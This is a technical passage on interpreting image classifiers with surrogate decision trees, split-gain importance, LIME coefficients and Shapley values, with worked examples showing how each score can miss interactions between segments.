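$$\text{both needed} = 0.3 + 0.2a + 0.2b + 0.2ab$$
$$\text{exclusive-or} = 0.5 + 0.4ab$$

The terms in $a$ and $b$ are the segments' separate effects, and the term in $ab$ is their interaction. Each term adds the square of its coefficient to the variance of the outputs. Splitting on A first removes only the variance due to A's separate effect. Splitting on B below it removes the variance due to both B's separate effect and the interaction, so the entire interaction counts toward the importance of the segment split second.

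"Either suffices" and "both needed" have identical scores because, apart from the baseline, they differ only in the sign of the interaction, which the formulas remove by squaring. A user would want to know which case applies, because hiding A alone in the full picture doesn't change the probability if either segment suffices, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 if both are needed.

The two cases produce the same scores only because each segment is shown in half of the masks. If each segment is instead shown with probability 0.9, A and B score 0.09 and 0.91 when either is enough, and 0.47 and 0.53 when both are needed. Even then, a reader can't tell from the scores alone which case applies, because two segments with unequal additive effects can produce the same scores.

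### When the first split gains nothing

CART's difficulty with the exclusive-or classifier also affects the importance scores. If the program stops at the root, there are no scores. If it splits on A anyway, the tree can then fit the outputs exactly, but B gets all the importance. A real image also has other segments, and splitting the root on A or B is no better than splitting it on a segment with no effect.

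Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, proved how damaging this is. They studied features with two equally likely values, which matches LIME's default way of drawing masks. A appears useful only after a split on B, and B only after a split on A. For $n$ masks and $d$ segments, the probability that a given mask's path ever includes A or B is at most

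$$\frac{2(\log_2 n + 2)}{d - 1}$$

With 1,000 masks and 50 segments, this is 0.49, so the result implies that a greedy tree leaves on average at least 51% of the variance on new masks unexplained, no matter how deep it grows.

Greedy trees can fail when segments interact without having separate effects. Tan and colleagues showed that these trees usually succeed if each interaction adds at most one segment that is not already part of the simpler effects. "Either suffices" and "both needed" meet this condition because A and B each have a separate effect. Weak separate effects help only to a limited extent. In one of their examples, halving a feature's separate effect quadruples the minimum number of samples.

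A program can avoid this problem by looking further ahead when it chooses a split. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes an algorithm that rates each candidate split by how well a greedy tree grown below it would perform. On data built to mislead greedy trees, it labels nearly every case correctly, while a greedy tree does little better than guessing. The method in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) also finds an exact depth-2 tree for exclusive-or data. Both papers concern trees that predict labels, but the idea also applies to regression trees. A better search improves the tree but does not correct the importance scores, since even an exact exclusive-or tree assigns all the importance to one segment.

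### What carries over from random forests

Most research on split-gain importance concerns random forests. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) generated 1,000 datasets of 120 records, each record with one continuous feature and four others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Even when no feature was related to the outcome, the continuous feature and those with many categories received higher scores. In another test, only the two-category feature mattered. It moved the probability of the outcome from 0.3 to 0.7, but its score still didn't stand out.

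Importance computed from a tree is biased toward features with many categories, because they can be split in more ways and so have more chances to look useful by luck. Two categories allow one split, four allow seven, and 20 allow 524,287. This bias disappears with masks, because every segment has only two values.

A related bias can remain. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) note in *The revival of the Gini importance?* that in genetic data the score also favours features whose less common value still appears fairly often. LIME chooses segments by coin toss, so each is shown about equally often, but in MPS-LIME a segment with many neighbours appears in more masks. Scores from such masks may partly reflect how often each segment was shown.

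Redundancy can still make importance scores misleading. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), which builds on a 2013 paper by Louppe and colleagues, gives the example of a feature that fully determines the outcome and another that is a slightly noisy copy of it. An ordinary tree splits on the better feature and gives the copy a score of zero, although the copy is almost as informative. Independently drawn masks contain no such copies, because whether one segment is shown does not predict whether another is, but the classifier itself can be redundant. If either segment A or segment B is enough for the classifier's prediction and the tree stops after a single split on A, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.

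Breiman and colleagues' original importance measure allowed for this. At each split, it credited each of the other features with the error that the feature's closest substitute for that split would have removed. With masks, a segment offers only one possible split, so the user can list the error reduction CART has already computed for every segment at every split. In the one-split tree for "either suffices", the reduction is 0.16 for both A and B. In the dog tree, the list shows the tie between the body and the grass.

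*Boosted decision trees* (2022) advises against taking such rankings at face value, partly because of redundancy and partly because the scores come from the same data used to fit the tree. The second reason applies whenever the masks are a sample. In the earlier group of 62 masks, whose outputs had a standard deviation of 0.2, splitting on the best of 46 irrelevant segments removes about 0.22 of squared error by chance. This amount depends on how much the outputs vary and how many segments are available to split on, but hardly at all on the size of the group. Since the number of groups doubles at each level, the total importance that arises by chance roughly doubles too.

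Suppose 1,000 masks have a total squared error of 90, and four levels of genuine splits remove 50. If the next two levels contain only chance splits, they remove about 3.6 and 6.5. Irrelevant segments then receive about 17% of the total credit. Li and Wang (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, likewise found that deep trees overrate irrelevant features more than shallow trees do. Because many segments share this credit, it is unlikely to displace a segment with a score of 0.7, but it can make the order of the low-scoring segments meaningless. A complete set of masks has no sampling noise, so no segment gets credit for fitting it.

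### Reporting size and direction

The simplest fix is to divide the error each segment removes by the total error instead of the error the tree removes. For the depth-2 dog tree, this gives 0.857 for the head and 0.119 for the body, with 0.024 left unexplained. The user should also report the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs. It is 0.32 for the dog photograph, but only 0.001 for a classifier that returns 0.500 for half the masks and 0.502 for the other half.

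The user can recover the sign by following the original photograph's path through the tree and recording how the average changes at each split. In the dog tree, the average starts at 0.45, rises by 0.30 when the path reaches the masks that show the head, and by another 0.15 when they also show the body. The starting average and the two changes add up to the tree's prediction of 0.90. In a tree for several classes, each class has its own changes. The split on the head raises the average for "dog" by 0.30 and lowers the average for "sheep" by 0.075.

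We can also compute the steps for the photograph itself instead of the whole neighbourhood. When both A and B are needed, the steps are +0.2 for A and +0.4 for B. When either suffices, the only step is +0.2 for A, because the path ends before reaching B. The steps therefore distinguish the two cases, but they still depend on which segment the tree happened to use first.

### Averaging over many trees

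Fitting many trees reduces the effect of that arbitrary order. If A and B are tied and each comes first in half of the trees, each has an average importance of 1/2. Refitting with new masks is not enough when A is consistently a little stronger, because A will still come first in nearly every tree. Random forests address this by considering only a random subset of features at each split.

In the extreme case, the program chooses every split at random and continues until it has used every segment. *Understanding Random Forests* derives the average importance over infinitely many such trees:

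$$\text{Imp}(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \frac{1}{\binom{d}{k}(d-k)} \sum_{|B| = k} G(s \mid B)$$

where $B$ is a set of $k$ other segments and $G(s \mid B)$ is the further reduction in error from splitting on $s$ after splitting on everything in $B$. If the data include every mask, the user can calculate this directly without growing any trees. For the dog photograph it gives shares of 0.874 for the head, 0.112 for the body and 0.014 for the grass, with no tie to break. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) connects scores of this type with Shapley values, another way of dividing credit.

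Ordinary trees, which always take the best split, can rank features differently from trees with random splits. *Understanding Random Forests* gives the example of a digital display with seven lights that shows the digits 0 to 9. With random splits, the two most important lights score 0.656 and 0.581. In ordinary trees, those scores rise to 0.835 and 0.799, four of the other five fall, and two pairs of lights swap places in the ranking.

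Averaging over trees does not remove the credit given to splits that are due to chance. A split's gain on the fitting data is never negative, so errors in the gains add up instead of cancelling out. Loecher (2020) points out in *Unbiased variable importance for random forests* that a forest's resistance to overfitting applies to its predictions and not to its default importance scores. To correct this, Li and Wang compute importance on data that the tree was not fitted to. The user can do the same for a surrogate tree by sending fresh masks through it and measuring how much each split reduces the error of the tree's stored averages. A split due to chance will usually increase this error and so receive negative credit.

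Strobl and colleagues also tested permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions become when one feature's values are shuffled. If the tree is exact, A and B receive equal importance, because shuffling either one causes a mean squared error of 0.16. But the error is 0.16 both when either segment suffices and when both are needed, so permutation importance cannot distinguish these cases. Averaging over random trees cannot either, since A and B each get half the credit in both cases.

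### Listing the smallest sufficient sets

A list of smallest sufficient sets does separate them. These sets are the sufficient reasons described earlier, except that they contain only shown segments and are checked against the classifier instead of the tree. If every segment in a set is shown, the classifier's probability is guaranteed to be at least a chosen value, whichever other segments are hidden. Removing any segment from the set breaks this guarantee.

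The smallest sets of visible segments sufficient for a probability of 0.9 are {A} and {B} for "either suffices", and {A, B} for "both needed". Exclusive-or also has {A, B}, so distinguishing it from "both needed" requires allowing hidden segments as conditions. Hiding both A and B is then also sufficient for exclusive-or, but not for the other two rules.

The sets also depend on the chosen probability, as the dog photograph shows.

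| Probability to guarantee | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | {head, body} |
| 0.50 | {head} |
| 0.25 | {head}, {body, grass} |

The last row shows that the grass matters only in combination with the body. The grass's importance score cannot show this in either the depth-2 tree or the exact tree.

With eight segments, a computer can check all 256 possible sets against the recorded outputs almost instantly, in 6,561 comparisons. With 50 segments, checking every mask is impossible, but the user can take a candidate set from a path in the tree, keep those segments visible, hide others at random and query the classifier. If 100 such masks all pass, the user can be 95% confident that the set fails on fewer than about 3% of masks drawn that way. This does not guarantee that the set always works, and the failures could include the picture the user cares about.

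Sufficient sets are less useful when many segments add small amounts independently. In the classifier where ten segments each add 0.09 to a baseline of 0.05, any five are enough to reach a probability of 0.5, so there are 252 smallest sufficient sets. A list of ten equal effects describes that classifier much better.

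## What no single importance score can show

Split-gain importance can give two interchangeable segments very different scores. Several other measures give such segments equal scores, but they also reduce each segment to one number, which cannot show how segments combine.

### Three other scores on the same classifiers

The simplest alternative is single removal, where the user hides only one segment of the photograph and records how far the probability falls. Another option is the segment's coefficient in the linear surrogate. If the data include every mask with equal weight, this coefficient is the average probability when the segment is shown minus the average when it is hidden.

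The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it. For an image, the program starts with every segment hidden, reveals the segments one at a time and notes how much the probability rises as each one appears. A segment's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_s = \sum_{B} \frac{|B|!\,(d-|B|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(p(B \cup \{s\}) - p(B)\bigr)$$

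where $d$ is the number of segments, $B$ runs over all sets of segments that exclude $s$, and $p(B)$ is the classifier's output when only the segments in $B$ are shown.

The table gives the scores of A and B for two of the earlier classifiers. One returns 0.9 if either segment is shown, and the other returns 0.9 only if both are shown. Both return 0.1 otherwise.

| Score | Either suffices | Both needed |
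|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Linear coefficient | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

When either segment is enough, the one that appears first raises the probability by 0.8 and the other adds nothing. When both are needed, the one that appears last adds the whole 0.8. Each segment comes first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so its average is 0.4 in both cases. A reader who subtracts A's 0.4 from the full probability of 0.9 would expect 0.5 after hiding A, but the classifier that needs either segment returns 0.9 and the one that needs both returns 0.1.

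Single removal does separate these two classifiers. However, it gives each segment a score of zero for the "either suffices" classifier, as it would for a classifier that ignores both segments. It also gives each segment 0.8 for the exclusive-or classifier, the same as for the classifier that needs both segments, although hiding both returns the exclusive-or classifier's output to 0.9.

All three scores in the table are weighted sums of the classifier's outputs, and a different weighted sum would not help. With eight segments, there are 256 outputs but only eight scores, so there are at least 248 independent ways to change the outputs without changing any of the scores.

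Adding a number for each pair of segments recovers some of the missing information. With all other segments visible, the user can compute

$$p(\text{both shown}) - p(\text{only A shown}) - p(\text{only B shown}) + p(\text{both hidden})$$

The interaction between two segments is −0.8 when either segment suffices, 0.8 when both are needed and 1.6 when they combine as an exclusive-or. Measuring it for every pair among a photograph's five highest-scoring segments takes ten queries, in addition to those for removing each segment alone. These pairwise measurements still do not capture interactions among three or more segments.

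When interactions are weaker, the scores agree better. These are the values for the invented dog photograph:

| Score | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Linear coefficient | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value | 0.583 | 0.183 | 0.033 |

All three give the same ranking. They differ on the grass because hiding it in the full photograph does not change the probability, but showing it when the body is visible and the head is hidden raises the probability.

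### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME estimates its coefficients from random masks. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that these coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of masks grows, provided the classifier's output is bounded. Their proof omits the small penalty LIME places on large coefficients, which leaves a least-squares fit. That fit depends on the sample only through averages over the masks, and these averages converge.

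The guarantee is weak in practice. The number of masks the theorem requires grows with the seventh power of the number of segments and includes the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width. At LIME's default width of 0.25, that factor alone is about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The coefficients may well stabilize with far fewer masks, but the theorem does not establish that 1,000 are enough.

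As the kernel width grows and the weights even out, the limit for segment $s$ approaches

$$\beta_s = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[p \mid s \text{ shown}] - \mathbb{E}[p]\bigr)$$

Each segment is shown in half of the masks, so this equals the shown-minus-hidden difference defined above. The tree's root split therefore matches the largest coefficient in a large random sample, as it did with the complete set of masks for the dog photograph, but the match holds only at the root.

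Garreau and Mardaoui also show that the limit is linear in the model, so the coefficients for a sum of two models are the sums of their coefficients. This explains the identical rows in the table above. Apart from the baseline, "either suffices" and "both needed" differ only in the sign of their interaction term, and with equal weights an interaction term adds nothing to either coefficient. Exclusive-or has only a baseline and an interaction term, so both of its coefficients are zero. A zero coefficient can also hide dependence on a single input. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict $x \sin x$ for $x$ between −4 and 4. The network reached an $R^2$ of 0.98, but a linear surrogate for it scored −0.01, because the curve is symmetric and its rises and falls cancel.

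For a classifier that simply adds up weighted pixel values, Garreau and Mardaoui find that a segment's coefficient is

$$\beta_s = \sum_{u \in s} \lambda_u\,(x_u - c_u)$$

where $\lambda_u$ is the weight of pixel $u$, $x_u$ its value and $c_u$ the value that replaces it. If the segment already matches the fill, the coefficient is zero however large the weights are. They confirm this on a handwritten digit with a black fill, where a black segment in a heavily weighted corner scores zero. A surrogate tree has the same limitation, since hiding that segment doesn't change the image.

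The coefficients for the shape detector depend heavily on the segmentation, because they halve with each extra segment that the shape covers. A shape inside one segment has a coefficient of 1, but if even a sliver of it falls in a neighbouring segment, the coefficient drops to about 0.5. When the shape is spread over five segments, each coefficient is about 0.06, whereas each Shapley value is 0.2.

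### The impossibility theorem for complete and linear scores

The loss of information is more serious when inputs vary continuously, as pixel brightness does. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that scores that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. Scores are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and a reference output, such as the average over other inputs. The theorem covers SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values, and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the real one. It requires a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

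A one-input example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the input is a brightness $b$, equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the user wants to explain the output at $b = 0.5$. One model returns $b^2$ and another returns $(1-b)^2$. Both return 0.25 at that point and average one third, so any complete method that uses the average as its reference must give both the same score, −0.083. Yet a slight increase in brightness raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so the user cannot tell from the score which way the output will move. If the method is also linear, adding the same effects of other inputs to both models leaves their brightness scores equal.

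The theorem proves that the score fails for some models in the class, but the score may still be informative for a typical trained network. A user with good evidence that a model is nearly additive can rule out many of the cases where the score fails.

The theorem does not apply directly to a tree fitted to masks. Each segment is either shown or hidden, so if a classifier depends on only one segment, a complete score determines that segment's effect exactly. The theorem also does not cover split-gain importance, which is neither complete nor linear. Its shares add up to 1 rather than to the change in the classifier's output, and it squares the differences between averages. It still fails on the two-segment classifiers. The steps along a photograph's path through the tree are complete but not linear, because the program uses the outputs to choose the splits. LIME's coefficients are linear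 but need not be complete. When either segment suffices, the baseline and the two coefficients add up to 1.1, but the classifier returns 0.9 with both segments shown.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. That advice suits masked images well, since answering each further question about a mask usually takes one query.

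In a newer preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a linear function of another. Choosing which of two such features ranks higher amounts to a coin flip, and they recommend averaging Shapley scores over many models. Independently drawn masks have no collinear segments, so the result does not apply to a tree fitted to them. It could matter for masking schemes that mostly show or hide neighbouring segments together.

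### The dispute over Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley scores even when the scores are exact. Their argument in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) relies on the smallest sufficient sets described in the previous section. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. They consider the version of the Shapley value that SHAP uses, which averages the output over all possible values of the features not yet revealed, rather than hiding those features.

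Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four features, each 0 or 1. The classifier returns 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For an input of four zeros, it returns 0. As long as features 2, 3 and 4 stay at 0, changing feature 1 makes no difference, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Changing any one of the other three changes the output to 1. But feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.172, and the others have −0.120 each, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

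The arithmetic is correct. All three inputs that produce a 1 have feature 1 set to 0, so fixing it at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The score measures this change in the average, but readers are likely to take it as a reason for the prediction. Feature 1 plays no part in securing the answer or changing it, so Marques-Silva and Huang reject the defence that its opposite sign warns readers that it works against the prediction.

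They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. The problem is less common for a single prediction. Each function has 16 inputs, and the misranking occurs in 105,184 of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature has the largest score in only 0.16% of the combinations. Trained image classifiers are not a random sample of all possible functions, so these percentages don't estimate how often the problem arises in photographs.

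Later papers extended the criticism. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misranking can occur with any number of features. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the concern that the result depends on the definition of a minimal explanation. The counterexamples still hold if "minimal" means having the fewest features, because a feature that belongs to no irreducible set cannot belong to a smallest set.

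*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a smaller example. Its model, rescaled to probabilities, returns 0.7 whenever A is shown, 0.9 if only B is shown and 0.1 if neither is. When both are shown, A alone guarantees the output of 0.7, yet SHAP's version of the Shapley value is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. Hiding the unrevealed segments instead of averaging over them gives 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so B still ranks first. Split-gain importance also fails the test, because an exact tree splits on B first and gives it 44% of the importance. But the tree's leaves do contain the right answer, since every path on which A is shown ends at 0.7.

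*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) offers one kind of defence. It accepts the counterexamples but attributes them to the quantity being divided, not to Shapley's formula. Its correction assigns a set of features the value 1 if the set is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise, then applies the same formula. In the last example, A's corrected score is 1 and B's is 0. Irrelevant features always receive 0. But the corrected scores still lose information about combinations. For a guaranteed probability of 0.9, A and B receive one half each whether either one suffices or both are needed.

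The other defence is that Shapley scores can show when a feature is safe to discard. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), a user can discard a feature if its SHAP value is zero throughout an extended set of inputs, which contains every combination of the values that the features take separately. For independently drawn masks, this means every possible mask. A zero for the original photograph is not enough. In the example above, A scores 0 when both segments are shown and when only B is shown, but −0.2 when both are hidden.

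The critics have established that a Shapley score does not measure relevance as they define it, but their definition is narrow. B is irrelevant to the guarantee of 0.7, but showing B when A is hidden raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and someone studying the classifier would probably want to know that. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is more moderate and advises against these scores except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

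Importance scores are also criticized for giving weight to features that have no statistical link to the correct answer. Suppose a classifier subtracts the brightness of the background from that of the object to correct for lighting. The background carries no information about the class, but *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, Shapley values and permutation importance among the methods that give such variables a non-zero score. That score is right for a user who asks what the classifier responds to, and misleading only for someone who wants to learn about the object. A surrogate tree may split on the background too.

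### When methods disagree

Because the scores measure different things, they often rank the parts of an input differently. Krishna and colleagues studied this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) by comparing six explanation methods on four datasets. Their measures included how many top features two explanations shared and whether the shared features had the same rank and sign. They found that the methods often disagreed, and that the data scientists they surveyed often resolved the disagreements with rules of thumb.

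Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with integrated gradients, summing the integrated gradients within each of LIME's segments. They took the five segments with the largest positive scores from each method and measured the overlap between the two lists with the Jaccard coefficient. On small CIFAR-10 images, the coefficient was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for the deepest of the four networks tested. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNet, 0.42 for DenseNet and 0.35 for Inception, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice. A value of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three of their five segments. The two methods agree when the model is linear, so disagreement is a reason to look for interactions, but does not prove there are any.

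Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those from nuSHAP, their program for estimating the corrected scores. They used rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top of the list. The average overlap was 0.84 on the iris flower data but 0.0 on handwritten digits, where no image scored above 0.06. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which fits the digits but not the flowers. The low overlap on digits doesn't show that nuSHAP's ranking is better, because nuSHAP treats a set of pixels as sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer for every matching image in a limited sample, and a small sample may contain no counterexample even when one exists.

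Rankings can also change when the same method is applied to a retrained model. In *Signal or noise?*, researchers trained networks on the same heart recordings with different random seeds. All the networks performed well, but their importance maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of the signal, so this need not be a fault in the scores. Either way, an explanation of one network should not be reused after the network is retrained.

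Agreement between methods is also weak evidence. The linear coefficient and the Shapley value agree perfectly on both two-segment classifiers, but neither shows how the classifiers differ. Scores from methods that rely on masking also may not describe a classifier's ordinary use, because the classifier may behave differently on masked images than on natural ones.

### Where a score is enough

If segments contribute independently, one number per segment is enough. In the classifier where ten segments each add 0.09, every segment scores 0.09 whether importance is measured by single removal, the linear coefficient or the Shapley value.

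Some scores also need few queries. Single removal takes 51 queries for a photograph with 50 segments, compared with LIME's usual 1,000, and it gives the exact fall in probability when one segment is hidden while all the others stay visible.

Even an imprecise score can suggest what to test, such as the snow behind the wolves. A user can then replace the snow, with and without the animal in view, and see what happens to the output. A low score is less helpful. For example, if snow covers six segments and any one of them is enough to keep the prediction the same, removing only one segment at a time gives all six a score of zero.

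### Choosing the evidence for a question

Contrastive sets are also useful for questions about combinations of features. Marques-Silva and Huang define a contrastive set as a smallest set of features whose values the user can change to alter the prediction. When either A or B suffices for a probability of 0.9, the only contrastive set is {A, B}. When both are needed, the contrastive sets are {A} and {B}. The smallest sufficient sets are the reverse, so both kinds of set distinguish the two classifiers.

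Whether a segment is necessary can also depend on which other segments are visible. In the photograph of the dog and the ball, the ball's segment was necessary for the answer "tennis ball" when everything else was visible, but not when segment 1 was hidden.

In the table, "every mask" means the complete set of recorded outputs. When an image has too many segments to record every output, a random sample can find exceptions but cannot rule them out.

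| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Is this segment necessary in the full photograph? | The output when only this segment is hidden |
| Is it necessary whatever else is shown? | The highest output among all masks that hide it |
| Is it sufficient? | The lowest output among all masks that show it |
| Is it redundant? | Little change when it is hidden alone, but a clear fall when it is hidden together with another segment that also matters little alone |
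| Does it favour class A over class B? | The change in the gap between the two classes' probabilities when it is hidden, measured on the same masked images |
| Would the model fail without this kind of evidence? | The model's accuracy on many labelled images that lack the evidence or break its link with the class |
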